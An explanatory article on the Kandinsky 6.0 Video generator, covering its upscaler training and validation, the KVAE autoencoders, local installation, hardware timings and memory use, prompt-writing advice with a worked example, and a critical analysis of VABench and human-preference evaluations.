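The first kind of damage follows Real-ESRGAN, a system for enlarging images. The software blurs and resizes the video, adds noise and compresses it, then repeats most of these steps more gently. The strength of the blur and noise stays the same throughout a clip because changing it from frame to frame would look unnatural. This damage affects sharpness but leaves shapes and movement intact.

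The second kind, based on CreativeVR, imitates the faults of generated video. The software warps the picture with a distortion that changes over time, then applies three or four other operations in random order, such as adding motion blur, blending neighbouring frames, or dropping frames and filling the gaps. For example, the hammer's handle might bend slightly during the swing in the damaged clip but stay straight in the good version.

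How well the method works depends on how closely the artificial damage resembles the generator's real faults. Training on both kinds of damage makes a close match more likely, but generated clips may have faults that neither kind imitates. The validation clips for the restoring transformer test this only partly, because they came from Kandinsky 5.0 Video Lite, not version 6.0.

### Grid patterns

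Upscaled video can have a faint grid or checkerboard pattern, most visible in smooth areas such as sky. The likely cause is the autoencoder, whose decoder turns each latent cell into a block of 16 by 16 pixels. If the decoder makes the same small error at the edge of every block, the error repeats every 16 pixels. This barely increases an ordinary pixel loss because the error at each pixel is tiny, but viewers notice the repetition.

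Kandinsky Lab added two terms to the training loss to suppress the 16-pixel grid. One uses a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a picture repeats at each spacing. In a training crop 256 pixels wide, the grid repeats 16 times, so it shows up at 16 cycles and at multiples such as 32 and 48. The loss compares the restored video with the real one at these frequencies. A brick wall that repeats every 16 pixels isn't penalized, because the pattern appears in both videos. The other term compares fine detail in general, which discourages checkerboards without encouraging blur.

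The final model seems to produce fewer unwanted fine patterns in smooth areas than earlier versions. When the upscaler quadruples the size, the score for these patterns (lower is better) rose from 0.437 to 0.534 after the switch to sparse attention, then fell to 0.423 after distillation. Real detail added by the upscaler can also affect the score, so the drop doesn't prove that the grid is gone. There is no version trained without the two terms for comparison.

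### Mixed results in validation

Kandinsky Lab tested the restoring transformer before and after its distillation on 912 video crops for each scale.

| Measure | ×2 before | ×2 after | ×4 before | ×4 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality (MUSIQ, higher is better) | 65.29 | 65.81 | 50.38 | 50.41 |
| Video quality (DOVER, higher is better) | 0.728 | 0.735 | 0.559 | 0.555 |
| Unwanted fine patterns (lower is better) | 0.607 | 0.571 | 0.534 | 0.423 |
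| Motion-compensated error (lower is better) | 0.653 | 0.683 | 0.648 | 0.678 |

The quality scores hardly changed, which is a good result for a model that previously needed four to eight evaluations. But the motion-compensated error rose by about 5 percent at both scales. To calculate it, the software estimates how everything moved between two frames, shifts one frame accordingly, and measures the remaining difference. A higher value can mean flicker, for example if wood grain changes from frame to frame. It can also mean sharper detail, since a small mistake in the motion estimate leaves a larger difference along a crisp edge. It's impossible to tell which from the figures, so the best check is to watch a textured surface in a moving shot.

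The developers tested the latent upscaler on 94 clips against plain enlargement of the decoded video. They measured PSNR, in decibels, which rises as the average squared pixel error falls. A gain of 3 decibels means about half the squared error.

| Clips | Difference at ×2 | Difference at ×4 |
|---|---|---|
| Kandinsky 5.0 collection, weak damage | −1.37 dB | +0.03 dB |
| 4K collection, weak Real-ESRGAN damage | −0.95 dB | +0.78 dB |
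| Camera movements across photographs | +0.36 dB | +1.02 dB |
| 4K collection, warping and motion damage | +2.16 dB | +3.26 dB |
| All clips | +0.11 dB | +1.30 dB |

At ×2, the scale that Full HD uses, the average gain amounts to only about 2.5 percent less squared error. The network did worse than plain enlargement on both groups of weakly damaged video, and its average gain depends on the heavily distorted clips. On 24 real clips without artificial damage, its motion-compensated error was also higher than that of plain enlargement, by 4.4 percent at ×2 and 8.3 percent at ×4.

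The latent upscaler is still a reasonable choice. At ×2, enlarging the latent without a trained network reached only 21.4 decibels, against 41.7 with one. The network is about as accurate as enlarging pixels, and faster. The restoring transformer can also correct some of the network's errors afterwards. But for Full HD, the reason to use the network is its speed.

There is less evidence about the output of the whole system, which is what users see. Kandinsky Lab chose the final version through side-by-side human comparisons but gives no percentages, and it doesn't compare its upscaler with others.

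### K-VAE and its successor

The decoder limits how sharp the upscaled video can be. *KVAE* (Shutkin, Parkhomenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the autoencoder family to which K-VAE belongs. According to Kandinsky Lab's list of open models, the version with the compression the upscaler uses has about 2 billion parameters, so it is larger than the restoring transformer.

K-VAE uses convolutions instead of attention. Convolutions combine each point only with its neighbours, so the model can process a long video in pieces while keeping a small memory of the preceding frames. It was trained on at most 129 frames at a time, but it also worked on videos of up to 400. The decoder has 5.3 times as many parameters as the encoder because it has to recreate detail that compression removed.

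K-VAE reached 35.2 decibels after compressing and reconstructing a standard set of 720p videos, which corresponds to a typical error of about 4 brightness levels out of 255. The autoencoders of Wan 2.2 and HunyuanVideo-1.5, which compress height, width and time as much as K-VAE does, reached 34.2 and 34.4 decibels. However, Wan 2.2's autoencoder did clearly better on a measure designed to reflect human perception.

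Shutkin and colleagues also trained a version whose encoder and decoder were equally wide. It reconstructed video more accurately, but a generator trained on its latents produced worse images. Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee good generation, because some latents preserve detail in a form that is difficult for a generator to learn.

The next generation, KVAE 3.0, addresses this more directly. CNews reported its release on 30 November 2026. According to *KVAE-3.0*, the new video autoencoder shrinks height and width by a factor of 32 each instead of 16, and stores 128 numbers per cell instead of 64. The latent therefore has a quarter as many cells and is half as large overall. During training, the latents also had to match features from V-JEPA, a network that learns to represent the content of video. This is meant to make the latents easier for a generator to learn.

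The stronger compression makes reconstruction less accurate. On the same set of videos, prepared slightly differently, reconstruction quality fell to 31.7 decibels, below two competing autoencoders. But when Kandinsky Lab trained generators under the same conditions, raters preferred the generator with the new autoencoder on every criterion to the one with the autoencoder from MiniMax-H3, a recent video model.

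The release also includes a smaller image autoencoder and one for stereo sound at 48 kHz, a sampling rate CNews describes as the standard in professional film and video production. In listening tests, generators trained with the sound autoencoder beat those using the autoencoders of LTX-2.5 and Stable Audio 3 on audio quality in more than 70 percent of comparisons. All three are open under the MIT licence.

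Kandinsky 6.0 Video would need retraining to use any of these autoencoders. A later model built with the new autoencoder could generate Full HD directly and use the prompt to form small letters and faces at that size. A five-second clip at about 1920 by 1088 pixels would have 60 × 34 × 31 = 63,240 tokens, only a quarter more than Kandinsky 6.0 Video needs for 864 by 480.

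## Making a clip, in GigaChat or on your own computer

GigaChat is the easiest place to make a Kandinsky clip, but CNews reported that it has offered a newer model, Kandinsky 6.5 Video, since 26 November 2026. In its announcement, which VSE42.RU ran as advertising, Sber doesn't mention a way to switch back to 6.0, and it mentions open weights only for the new upscaling models, Kandinsky SR 2.0. Anyone who wants version 6.0, for example to repeat a test or build on the weights, will probably need to run it outside GigaChat.

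### Using GigaChat

The procedure has changed little between the two versions.

1. Open the Video tab and describe the scene and its sound in ordinary language.
2. To start from a picture, upload it and describe the sound that should go with it. Version 6.5 also accepts a last frame, as well as photographs of people, objects or places that should appear in the scene.
3. If you don't want sound, ask for a silent video in the prompt.
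4. Choose the quality before sending the request. With 6.0, the choices were SD, HD and Full HD, and SD was the fastest. With 6.5 you also choose the length.

Version 6.5 raises the maximum length from five seconds to ten and the maximum resolution to 2K. Version 6.0 was free in GigaChat, but Sber did not state a price or daily limit in its announcement of 6.5, so it is worth checking the current terms before planning a large project.

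According to VSE42.RU, 6.0 searches for reference pictures when a prompt includes something unfamiliar to it, such as a new film character. This search is probably part of the GigaChat service, because the downloadable model accepts only text and a first frame. If the search finds the wrong character, you can upload a picture of the right one. On your own computer, you can describe the object's shape and colours instead of relying on its name, or supply a first frame that shows it.

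The announcements don't mention a control for the seed, the number that determines the starting noise. Without that control, a small change to the prompt can also change the face and the room, which makes it hard to correct one fault at a time. This is a good reason to run the model yourself if you need many revisions of the same shot.

### Choosing a version for your own computer

You can choose Lite or Pro, the full or the distilled model, and SD or Full HD. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* gives generation times for seven graphics cards. The table below lists the times for four of those cards, in seconds per five-second clip.

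| Version | RTX 5060 Ti, 16 GB | RTX 4090, 24 GB | RTX 5090, 32 GB | H100, 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite distilled, SD | 174 | 68 | 44 | 31 |
| Lite distilled, Full HD | 608 | 209 | 140 | 78 |
| Lite full, SD | 835 | 268 | 201 | 143 |
| Lite full, Full HD | 1,287 | 409 | 296 | 192 |
| Pro distilled, SD | 718 | 235 | 175 | 88 |
| Pro distilled, Full HD | 1,153 | 381 | 270 | 133 |
| Pro full, SD | 3,144 | 955 | 768 | 352 |
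| Pro full, Full HD | 3,571 | 1,097 | 863 | 400 |

The distilled Pro model in SD is the best starting point for most people. The full Pro model takes about four times as long, and raters found no clear advantage in its clips. The full Lite model was slower than the distilled Pro on all seven cards.

The distilled Lite model is useful for testing the wording of a prompt. On an RTX 4090 it makes about 50 clips an hour, compared with 15 for the distilled Pro. But Lite and Pro are different networks, so the same seed won't give the same clip in both. A Lite draft can show that a line of speech is too long, but not where Pro will place the speaker.

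On a given GPU, Full HD adds nearly the same amount of time whichever model made the clip, because the upscaler does the same work. It adds about 45 to 50 seconds on an H100, nearly two and a half minutes on an RTX 4090, and more than seven minutes on an RTX 5060 Ti. It's faster to make drafts in SD, note the seed of the best one and run that seed again in Full HD. The generator works at the same size in both modes, so the clip should have the same content. With distilled Pro on an RTX 4090, eight SD drafts and one Full HD run take 38 minutes, compared with 51 minutes for eight attempts in Full HD.

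The model makes landscape clips (864 by 480 pixels in SD, 1920 by 1080 in Full HD), portrait clips (480 by 864 in SD, 1080 by 1920 in Full HD) and square clips (512 by 512 in SD, 1080 by 1080 in Full HD). Landscape is the safest choice for speech, since the model learned to link picture and sound almost entirely from landscape clips.

### Why ten times fewer evaluations is only four times faster

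The full model nominally needs 100 function evaluations and the distilled model 10, but distillation cuts Pro's SD generation time on an RTX 4090 only about fourfold, from 955 to 235 seconds. This is mostly because MagCache already speeds up the full model in all these measurements.

Neighbouring steps often change the clip in nearly the same way, so MagCache tracks the size of the changes and, when the next one should closely resemble the last, reuses the stored result instead of running the network again. In Pro's SD mode, the network runs for 49 of the 100 evaluations. The distilled model doesn't use MagCache, since its ten steps are large and differ more from each other. It runs the network 10 times, which would make it at most 4.9 times as fast as Pro with MagCache.

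The remaining difference comes largely from work that both versions do once per clip, such as encoding the prompt and decoding the latents into frames and sound. In Full HD, the upscaler adds a large fixed amount of time to both, and the speedup on the same card falls to 2.9 times.

### Fitting Pro onto a 16 GB card

The generator's 29 billion parameters take about 58 GB at two bytes each, far more than any consumer graphics card can hold. Even Lite doesn't fit if everything stays on the card, because the text encoder and intermediate results need memory too. The table gives peak memory in gibibytes (GiB), which are about 7 percent larger than gigabytes.

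| Setting | SD | Full HD |
|---|---|---|
| Pro, all on the card | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Lite, all on the card | 43.5 | 44.8 |
| Preset for 24 and 32 GB cards, Lite or Pro | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| Preset for 16 GB cards, Lite or Pro | 7.9 | 12.3 |

The presets work because the network uses its transformer blocks one after another. The weights stay in the computer's main memory, and the graphics card holds only two blocks at a time. While the card computes one block, the software copies the next one over. It then removes the finished block from the card and continues through all 60, repeating the process for every evaluation of the network. Lite and Pro therefore need the same amount of graphics memory.

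Streaming the blocks this way adds little time. One Pro block takes up about 1 GB, which a modern graphics slot can transfer in roughly 0.04 seconds. An evaluation takes just under 20 seconds on an RTX 4090, or about a third of a second per block, so the next block arrives long before the card finishes the current one. On an H100, the developers found that streaming changed the total time by only a few percent.

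The limit is then main memory. With the 16 GB preset, Pro needs about 58 GiB. A computer with 64 GB can just manage this, leaving about 6 GiB for the operating system and other programs. If the system runs short, it moves some of the weights to the disk. A simple solid-state drive that reads half a gigabyte per second would need two seconds per block, six times as long as the computation. The typical signs are constant disk activity and a mostly idle graphics card. Closing the browser may fix this. If it doesn't, the remaining options are to use Lite or add memory.

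Graphics memory is tight too. On a real 16 GB card, the process took up 15.1 of the 15.6 GiB available, so another program using the card can cause an out-of-memory error. The SD figure is 7.9 GiB, so a 12 GB card might also work at that resolution, but the developers provide no preset for one. The extra memory on a 32 GB card doesn't increase speed, and the RTX 5090 is faster than the RTX 4090 because it has a faster processor.

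### Why the 16 GB preset makes a different clip

Streaming doesn't change the calculation. The upscaler's memory-saving settings change about 12 percent of the pixels by one brightness level, which nobody will notice.

The text encoder's 7 billion parameters take up about 14 GB at 16 bits each, so the 16 GB preset stores them at 4 bits each and removes the encoder from the card once it has processed the prompt. At 4 bits, each parameter can take only 16 different values within its group. This rounding slightly changes the encoder's output for the same prompt, so the generator produces a different clip, in which the captain may have another face or stand on the other side of the deck.

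The new clip isn't necessarily worse, and the developers don't report a loss of quality. The change matters if you want to reproduce a clip that someone made on a larger card, or to compare two settings fairly. In those cases, you can run the full text encoder on the computer's main processor, which takes about 10 seconds and gives the same clip as the 32 GB preset.

### Installing the software

Kandinsky Lab published the code on GitHub and the weights on Hugging Face, along with a version for Diffusers, a widely used Python library for image and video models. Sber also planned support for ComfyUI and several other tools, including FAL, a cloud service for people without a suitable graphics card.

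Kandinsky Lab's *Kandinsky 5.0 I2I Lite* gives the usual installation steps for the previous generation, which are to download the repository with Git, open its folder, and install the listed packages with Python's package manager. Version 6.0 has its own repository, and the instructions there take precedence. A 5.0 installation will probably need an update, because the lab measured the older model with PyTorch 2.8, the library that runs the network. Block streaming in 6.0 needs PyTorch 2.13. The compiled model fails when it runs with version 2.10.

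Compilation translates parts of the network into code optimized for the card, which can make the first run noticeably slower. The times in the table exclude this warm-up, loading the weights and saving the video file, so the second clip is a better guide to speed. Streaming doesn't work with CUDA graphs, compilation of the whole model, or the Magi compiler that speeds up the upscaler on an H100. If a run fails immediately, these are the first options to turn off.

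The best first test is the distilled Lite model in SD with a one-sentence prompt. If that works, the installation is fine, and any problem that appears after switching to Pro or Full HD is probably due to a lack of memory.

ComfyUI lets users build a workflow from on-screen boxes called nodes, without writing code. Its guide to Kandinsky 5.0, *kandinsky 5*, covers two common faults that are likely to recur with 6.0. If the ready-made workflow is missing from the templates, ComfyUI may be out of date. If a workflow opens with missing nodes, either the program is too old or some nodes failed to load at startup. The desktop edition gets new models later than the other editions because it follows the stable releases. A workflow for Kandinsky 5.0 will load a silent model, so its version number is also worth checking.

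### Writing the prompt

A prompt for the open model starts with the scene. Spoken words go between &lt;S&gt; and &lt;E&gt;, and the description of the sound goes between &lt;AUDCAP&gt; and &lt;ENDAUDCAP&gt;. The training captions use the same markers, so their exact form matters. The technical report's description of those captions has a lowercase "s" in the first marker, so it is safer to copy all four from a sample prompt in the repository.

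It helps to put the subject and the type of shot first in the prompt, because CLIP's limit of 77 tokens is only about 50 to 60 English words. CLIP's vocabulary was built for English, so a Russian word usually takes up several tokens and a Russian prompt reaches the limit in far fewer words.

The prompt should be detailed, like most of the training captions, and name the camera movement. Plain terms such as "static camera" or "slow pan to the left" are likely to work best, because Kandinsky Lab gave the captioning model motion labels when it prepared captions for fine-tuning and for the first-frame mode.

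A spoken line has to fit into five seconds. People speak English at about two and a half words per second. With half a second of silence at each end, there is room for this many words:

(5 − 0.5 − 0.5) × 2.5 = 10 words

Ten words is the upper limit, and six to eight is safer. Russian words are longer on average, so five to seven is a sensible range for Russian.

Short lines are also more likely to come out without mistakes. In Kandinsky Lab's test, Pro's word error rate was 0.117. If each word independently had that chance of being wrong, a six-word line would be perfect 47 percent of the time and a ten-word line 29 percent. With four attempts, the chance of at least one perfect take would be 92 percent for the short line and 74 percent for the long one. These figures are rough because errors cluster in difficult words and bad clips, but they are a good reason to make several takes.

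### A worked example

Suppose you want a clip of an old clockmaker who has just repaired a watch. A first attempt might be:

> An old clockmaker sits in his workshop and repairs a pocket watch. He says: &lt;S&gt; This watch belonged to my grandfather, and nobody has managed to make it run for more than forty years. &lt;E&gt; &lt;AUDCAP&gt; Ticking and music. &lt;ENDAUDCAP&gt;

The line has 19 words and would take about 7.6 seconds to say at a normal pace. The model would have to rush it, leave words out or stop in the middle. The prompt also doesn't specify the distance from the camera, so the clockmaker could be a small figure with a mouth only a few pixels wide. "Ticking and music" leaves open which should be louder and what kind of music to use.

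A revised version deals with all three problems:

> Medium close-up of an old clockmaker with a short grey beard and round glasses, facing the camera at his workbench. Warm lamplight, static camera. He holds a brass pocket watch next to his ear and listens for a moment. Then he smiles and says in a low, slightly hoarse voice: &lt;S&gt; Forty years, and it's ticking again. &lt;E&gt; &lt;AUDCAP&gt; The soft, regular ticking of a pocket watch, close to the microphone. After a second, an elderly man speaks calmly in a small, quiet room. &lt;ENDAUDCAP&gt;

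The line now has six words and takes about two and a half seconds to say. He listens for a second first, so he finishes after about three and a half seconds, which leaves time for the smile. The face is large enough for clear lip movements. The watch gives the ticking a visible source, and the small room indicates what kind of echo the voice should have.

The music has disappeared without a request for "no music". Training captions mostly describe what a clip contains, so the word "music" may lead a model to add music even when "no" comes before it. Describing the quiet room is usually safer than listing the sounds it shouldn't have.

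If the voice in the new clip is good but the ticking is too faint, you can keep the seed and change only the description of the ticking. Any change to the prompt affects the whole generation, but the result should be closer to the first clip than it would be with a new seed.

### Choosing a first frame

A good first frame resembles those in the training data. It is sharp, shows the start of an action or a pause in it, and has the whole main object in view.

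For the clockmaker, a suitable picture would show him with the watch already in his hand, his mouth closed and his whole head in the frame. A picture taken mid-word would be a poor choice, because the model would first have to finish a mouth movement from some other sentence. Pictures of a dancer in the air or a ball in flight have the same problem. If your only picture shows the peak of an action, you can ask for something that follows naturally, such as the dancer landing.

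It's better to crop the picture yourself, because if the software crops it automatically, it may cut off the top of someone's head. The landscape format is slightly wider than 16:9, so an ordinary video frame loses only about 1 percent of its height, while a photograph in the 4:3 format of most phones loses about a quarter.

The captions for these training frames described the picture and then its expected continuation, with sound. A prompt should likewise describe what is already visible in one sentence, then what happens next. It should also describe the voice, because the image affects the sound only indirectly. If the prompt includes only "he speaks", the clockmaker may get the voice of a much younger man. The prompt should not contradict the picture. If his beard is white in the photograph and grey in the prompt, the model may change its colour during the clip.

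### Common faults in the clip

There are no known independent tests of version 6.0 on home computers, so the remedies below are based on how the model works and how Kandinsky Lab trained it.

| Fault | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Speech is rushed or stops in mid-sentence | The line is too long | Cut it to six to eight words |
| The character says something else, or nothing | Wrong markers, or ordinary word errors | Compare the markers with a sample prompt, then try new seeds |
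| The mouth is blurred or doesn't fit the words | The face is too small or turned away | Ask for a close-up from the front, in landscape format |
| The wrong person speaks | The prompt doesn't distinguish the speakers | Describe the speaker just before the line, or show only one person |
| A blow and its sound don't coincide | Several similar events follow quickly, or something hides the contact | Ask for one clear blow in full view |
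| An uploaded picture changes abruptly | It shows the middle of an action, or the prompt contradicts it | Use an earlier moment and describe what the picture shows |
| Lettering is unreadable | The letters have too few pixels | Make the sign much larger, or add the text in a video editor |

Before changing a prompt to fix a fault, it helps to make three or four clips from the same prompt with different seeds. If only one clip has the fault, the starting noise probably caused it. If all of them do, the prompt or the picture is the more likely cause. It's best to check the SD version before upscaling, since the upscaler can sharpen a face but can't repair the timing or the words.

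### Longer scenes and exact speech

To make a video longer than five seconds with version 6.0, you can use the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next. The first clip should end in a pause, so its prompt could finish with the clockmaker lowering the watch and looking at it in silence. You can take the frame from the SD clip, which already has the right size.

Sound is the weak point of this method because the new clip starts with a picture but no recording of the voice. The clockmaker may sound like a different man after the cut, and the ticking may change in pitch or rhythm. Repeating the voice description word for word should help but can't guarantee a match. It's safer to let him speak in only one of the clips, or to put a continuous background sound under both in a video editor. Small errors in the picture also accumulate, because the model treats faults in each clip's first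 frame as part of the scene.

If the exact words or a particular voice matter most, a recording is a better starting point than a prompt. Sber released Kandinsky Avatar 1.0 in early November 2026, also under the MIT licence. According to iXBT.com's *Оживить фото и заставить говорить* (2026), its models create a talking person from a photograph and an audio recording. For the clockmaker, you could record an actor saying the full 19-word sentence and use that audio for the avatar, so the model wouldn't have to pronounce anything itself.

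## Testing the quality claims

In its launch announcement, which VSE42.RU ran as advertising, Sber promises clean sound, natural movement and lips that move with the speech, but it describes no tests of these claims. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* reports Kandinsky Lab's own tests. The team ran VABench, a public benchmark in which other AI models score the clips, and asked people to compare pairs of clips. The two methods gave conflicting results on whether Kandinsky synchronizes sound and picture better than LTX 2.5, the successor to LTX-2.

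### What VABench measures

*VABench* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 778 text prompts and 521 starting pictures. These cover seven categories, including animals, music, human sounds and complex scenes. Language models wrote the prompts and people checked them.

| Score | Judged by | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Speech quality | NISQA | How good and natural listeners would probably find the speech |
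| Audio aesthetics | Audiobox | Enjoyment, usefulness and production quality, minus complexity |
| Text-video, text-audio and audio-video match | ViCLIP, CLAP and ImageBind | Whether each pair has similar content |
| Lip-sync | A method based on LatentSync | How well lip movements match the speech |
| Desynchronization | Synchformer | The estimated offset between sound and picture |
| Alignment, expressiveness, audio realism, visual realism | A multimodal language model | Ratings from 1 to 5 |
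| Audio questions, visual questions | A multimodal language model | The share of 3 to 7 detailed questions per clip that the clip satisfies |

For the hammering scene, one visual question might be whether wood chips fly at each strike. A clip that passes four of five such questions scores 0.8, and the benchmark averages these scores over all clips.

Several of these scores are narrower than their names suggest. The speech quality score doesn't depend on the words, so the pirate captain could shout the wrong words and still score well. Kandinsky Lab therefore added word error rate, which isn't part of VABench. The audio aesthetics score includes a penalty for complexity, so a captain shouting over wind, waves and creaking planks may score lower than a single voice in a quiet room. The lip-sync score covers only speech clips in which the software detects a talking head. If a model often shows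 speakers turned away from the camera, its average covers fewer clips, and perhaps easier ones.

### How well the scores agree with people

Hua and colleagues checked their benchmark in a pilot study. Six professional evaluators rated clips from Veo 3 and two sequential systems for meaning, synchronization and realism, each on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers then calculated how often each system beat the others, first from the human ratings and then from the benchmark scores, and found a strong correlation between the two.

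This is weak evidence, because each correlation uses only three points, one per system. With so few, two unrelated sets of numbers correlate above 0.9 about one time in seven. The study also compared systems of very different designs, which are probably easier to rank than two similar models. It checked the desynchronization score but not lip-sync.

Synchformer did worse in Guan and colleagues' larger test, agreeing with professional raters on only 60.4 percent of speech pairs. Averaging over hundreds of clips removes much of the random error in such a score, but not a systematic bias toward one model's style.

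VABench's scores can also contradict each other. Of the nine systems Hua and colleagues tested on text prompts, Sora 2 had the worst desynchronization, 0.717, but the language model gave it the second-highest rating for alignment, which is supposed to include timing.

### Kandinsky and LTX 2.5 on VABench

Kandinsky Lab ran the benchmark on Lite, Pro and LTX 2.5. The best result in each row is in bold. Higher scores are better except for desynchronization and word error rate.

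| Score | LTX 2.5 | Lite | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech quality | 1.427 | 1.477 | **1.496** |
| Audio aesthetics | 3.307 | 3.323 | **3.345** |
| Text-video match | 0.185 | 0.227 | **0.229** |
| Text-audio match | 0.307 | **0.374** | 0.367 |
| Audio-video match | 0.258 | 0.245 | **0.268** |
| Lip-sync | 1.567 | 1.761 | **2.072** |
| Desynchronization | 0.521 | 0.474 | **0.396** |
| Alignment | **4.527** | 4.351 | 4.329 |
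| Expressiveness | **4.360** | 4.334 | 4.312 |
| Visual realism | 4.366 | 4.459 | **4.485** |
| Audio realism | 3.663 | **3.900** | 3.893 |
| Audio questions | 0.688 | **0.697** | 0.630 |
| Visual questions | 0.617 | **0.691** | 0.652 |
| Word error rate | **0.099** | 0.103 | 0.117 |

Pro leads in seven of the 14 rows, Lite in four and LTX 2.5 in three. Compared with LTX 2.5 alone, Pro does better in ten rows and worse in four. Its clearest advantages are in synchronization, where its lip-sync score is 32 percent higher and its desynchronization is 24 percent lower. LTX 2.5 gets slightly more words right.

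Counting the rows in which each model leads gives a tiny lead the same weight as a large one. One way to judge a lead is to compare it with the spread of the nine systems' scores on the same measure in Hua and colleagues' table. Pro's lead in audio aesthetics is 0.038, about a twentieth of the spread for that measure. LTX 2.5's lead in alignment is 0.198, nearly three quarters of the spread for alignment.

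Kandinsky Lab gives no margins of error for the benchmark, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. For example, the word error rates of Pro and LTX 2.5 differ by 0.018. If the speech prompts contain 1,000 words in total, the margin of error on that difference would be about 0.027, which is larger than the difference. The real margin would probably be wider, since errors cluster in bad clips.

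Another reason for caution is that Lite and Pro each beat the other in seven rows, although Pro is almost ten times as large. Either the extra 26 billion parameters help mainly with speech quality, synchronization and the look of the picture, or VABench doesn't measure some of what they improve. A human comparison of the two models could show which explanation is right, but Kandinsky Lab doesn't report one.

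The scores also suggest that generated clips are still well short of good real footage. Pro averaged 2.072 for lip-sync and 0.396 for desynchronization, while the filters for the training clips required at least 3 and below 0.1, respectively. Pro's averages would miss both cutoffs if the benchmark uses the same scales as the filters.

Kandinsky's scores don't seem comparable with those of Veo 3 or Sora 2 in Hua and colleagues' table. The lowest speech quality in that table is 2.116, while the three models Kandinsky Lab tested all score between 1.4 and 1.5. It is unlikely that three newer models all produce worse speech than the weakest system of 2025. A difference in the test setup is a more plausible reason, and it could affect other rows too.

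The settings within Kandinsky Lab's test weren't identical either. The Kandinsky models generated clips at 768 by 512 pixels, while LTX 2.5 ran in its two-stage Full HD mode. LTX 2.5 scored 0.185 for text-video match, lower than every system in Hua and colleagues' table, whereas both Kandinsky models scored within the normal range. LTX 2.5 may follow these prompts less well, or it may have needed prompts in a different style. Kandinsky Lab doesn't describe how it adapted the prompts for each model.

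### How the human test works

In the human test, an annotator watches side-by-side clips that two different models made from the same prompt. The test hides the models' names, places each clip on the left or right at random, and shuffles the order of the pairs. The annotator can replay, pause and zoom.

The sound is off at first. The annotator answers five questions about the picture:

1. Which clip looks better overall, regardless of the prompt?
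2. Which has fewer artifacts, such as extra fingers, flicker or objects that change for no reason?
3. Which has more realistic motion?
4. Which follows the visual part of the prompt better?
5. Which reproduces the requested camera movement?

The annotator then turns on the sound and judges speech quality, synchronization, overall audio quality, how well the sound follows the prompt, and which clip better solves the user's task as a whole. For clips that start from a picture, the annotator also judges how well they preserve it. Every question allows a tie, and some allow "not applicable", for example if neither clip has speech.

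Annotators judge the picture first, without sound, so a pleasant voice can't improve the marks for lighting or motion. But they judge the sound after deciding which picture they like, and that preference may influence them.

Several people judge each pair, and the majority decides. This removes some careless answers but also makes preferences look stronger than they are for a single viewer. If each annotator has a 60 percent chance of choosing the better clip and there are no ties, a majority of three chooses it 65 percent of the time and a majority of five 68 percent. The description of the method omits how many people judged each pair, how often they agreed, and where the prompts came from.

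Each criterion has about 200 or more pairs. A full comparison of two models includes 10 questions about clips made from text and 11 about clips made from a picture. If the models were equally good, about one of the 21 results would still be statistically significant by chance at the usual 95 percent level. Several significant results that point the same way are therefore much more convincing than one.

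### Turning votes into a preference share

With so many ties, the same votes can produce very different percentages. For example, Pro after reinforcement learning beat its earlier version on synchronization in 41 percent of speech-focused pairs and lost in 17 percent, with 42 percent ties. If half of the ties go to each version, as in the comparison of the distilled and full models, the result is:

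preference share = 41 + 42/2 = 62 percent

If you ignore the ties instead, the new version wins 41 of 58 decided pairs, or 71 percent. Its outright wins make up only 41 percent of all pairs, which sounds like a defeat. All three figures are correct, but only the 62 percent is easy to compare with an even result of 50 percent.

To find the margin of error, give each win a value of 1, each tie 0.5 and each loss 0. The variance of these values is

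0.41 × 1² + 0.42 × 0.5² − 0.62² = 0.131

and for 200 independent pairs the margin is

1.96 × √(0.131 / 200) = 0.05

The preference share is therefore 62 percent, give or take 5 points, which is clearly above 50. With a similar number of ties, a share of 53 percent would not be clearly above 50. The 5-point margin is valid only if the pairs are independent. If the 200 pairs came from 50 prompts with four clips each, one unusually easy prompt would count four times, and the true margin would probably be wider.

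### What people preferred

The table shows which model annotators favoured on each criterion in the comparison with LTX 2.5. An asterisk marks the leads that Kandinsky Lab describes as statistically significant.

| Criterion | Clips from text | Clips from a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Overall visual quality | Kandinsky* | Kandinsky |
| Artifacts | Kandinsky | About equal |
| Motion realism | Kandinsky | Kandinsky |
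| Following the visual prompt | Kandinsky | About equal |
| Camera movement | About equal | Kandinsky |
| Speech quality | Kandinsky* | Kandinsky |
| Synchronization | LTX 2.5 | LTX 2.5 |
| Overall audio quality | LTX 2.5 | LTX 2.5 |
| Following the sound prompt | LTX 2.5 | LTX 2.5 |
| Solving the task as a whole | Kandinsky* | About equal |

Kandinsky's advantage is clearest when a clip starts from text. The gap narrows when it starts from a picture, perhaps because the picture already sets the composition, lighting and appearance of the people. The text-to-video result for camera movement means little, since most of the prompts didn't ask for any.

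Annotators in the human test preferred Kandinsky's speech, but LTX 2.5 had the lower word error rate on the benchmark. These results can be reconciled because the annotators' question about speech covers how natural and intelligible the voice is, as well as the lips and facial expression if the speaker is visible. Wrong words count as errors under a separate question about following the sound prompt, where LTX 2.5 led. So Kandinsky's captain probably sounds and looks more convincing, while LTX 2.5's is slightly more likely to say exactly what the prompt requested.

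### Why the results on synchronization conflict

Annotators favoured LTX 2.5 on synchronization, but Pro did better on both of VABench's dedicated synchronization measures. LTX 2.5 did much better, however, on VABench's alignment score, which covers timing as well as whether sound and picture make sense together.

The human result is less certain than it looks in the table. Many of the comparisons were ties, and Kandinsky Lab doesn't describe LTX 2.5's lead on synchronization as significant. Annotators may also have missed small timing errors that still affect an average score. If most of Pro's advantage comes from offsets too short to notice, the software's timing measurements could be correct, but viewers wouldn't benefit from the difference.

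The two methods also cover different events. VABench's lip-sync score applies only to talking faces, while the human question also includes impacts, doors and other sounds with a visible cause. Kandinsky could be better at matching speech to lips while LTX 2.5 is better at synchronizing other sounds. That would fit the annotators' preference for Kandinsky's speech, which they judged partly on lip sync. It fits the desynchronization score less well, because that score covers both kinds of event and still favours Kandinsky.

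Kandinsky's training is another likely cause. The developers used VABench's lip-sync and desynchronization measures to select the 7 million matched training segments. This is fairly harmless, since most real clips that pass are well synchronized. Reinforcement learning is the greater risk, because it trained the model directly on a lip-sync score from the same family and on a desynchronization score. The rewards also included CLAP and Audiobox Aesthetics, which VABench uses for text-audio match and audio aesthetics.

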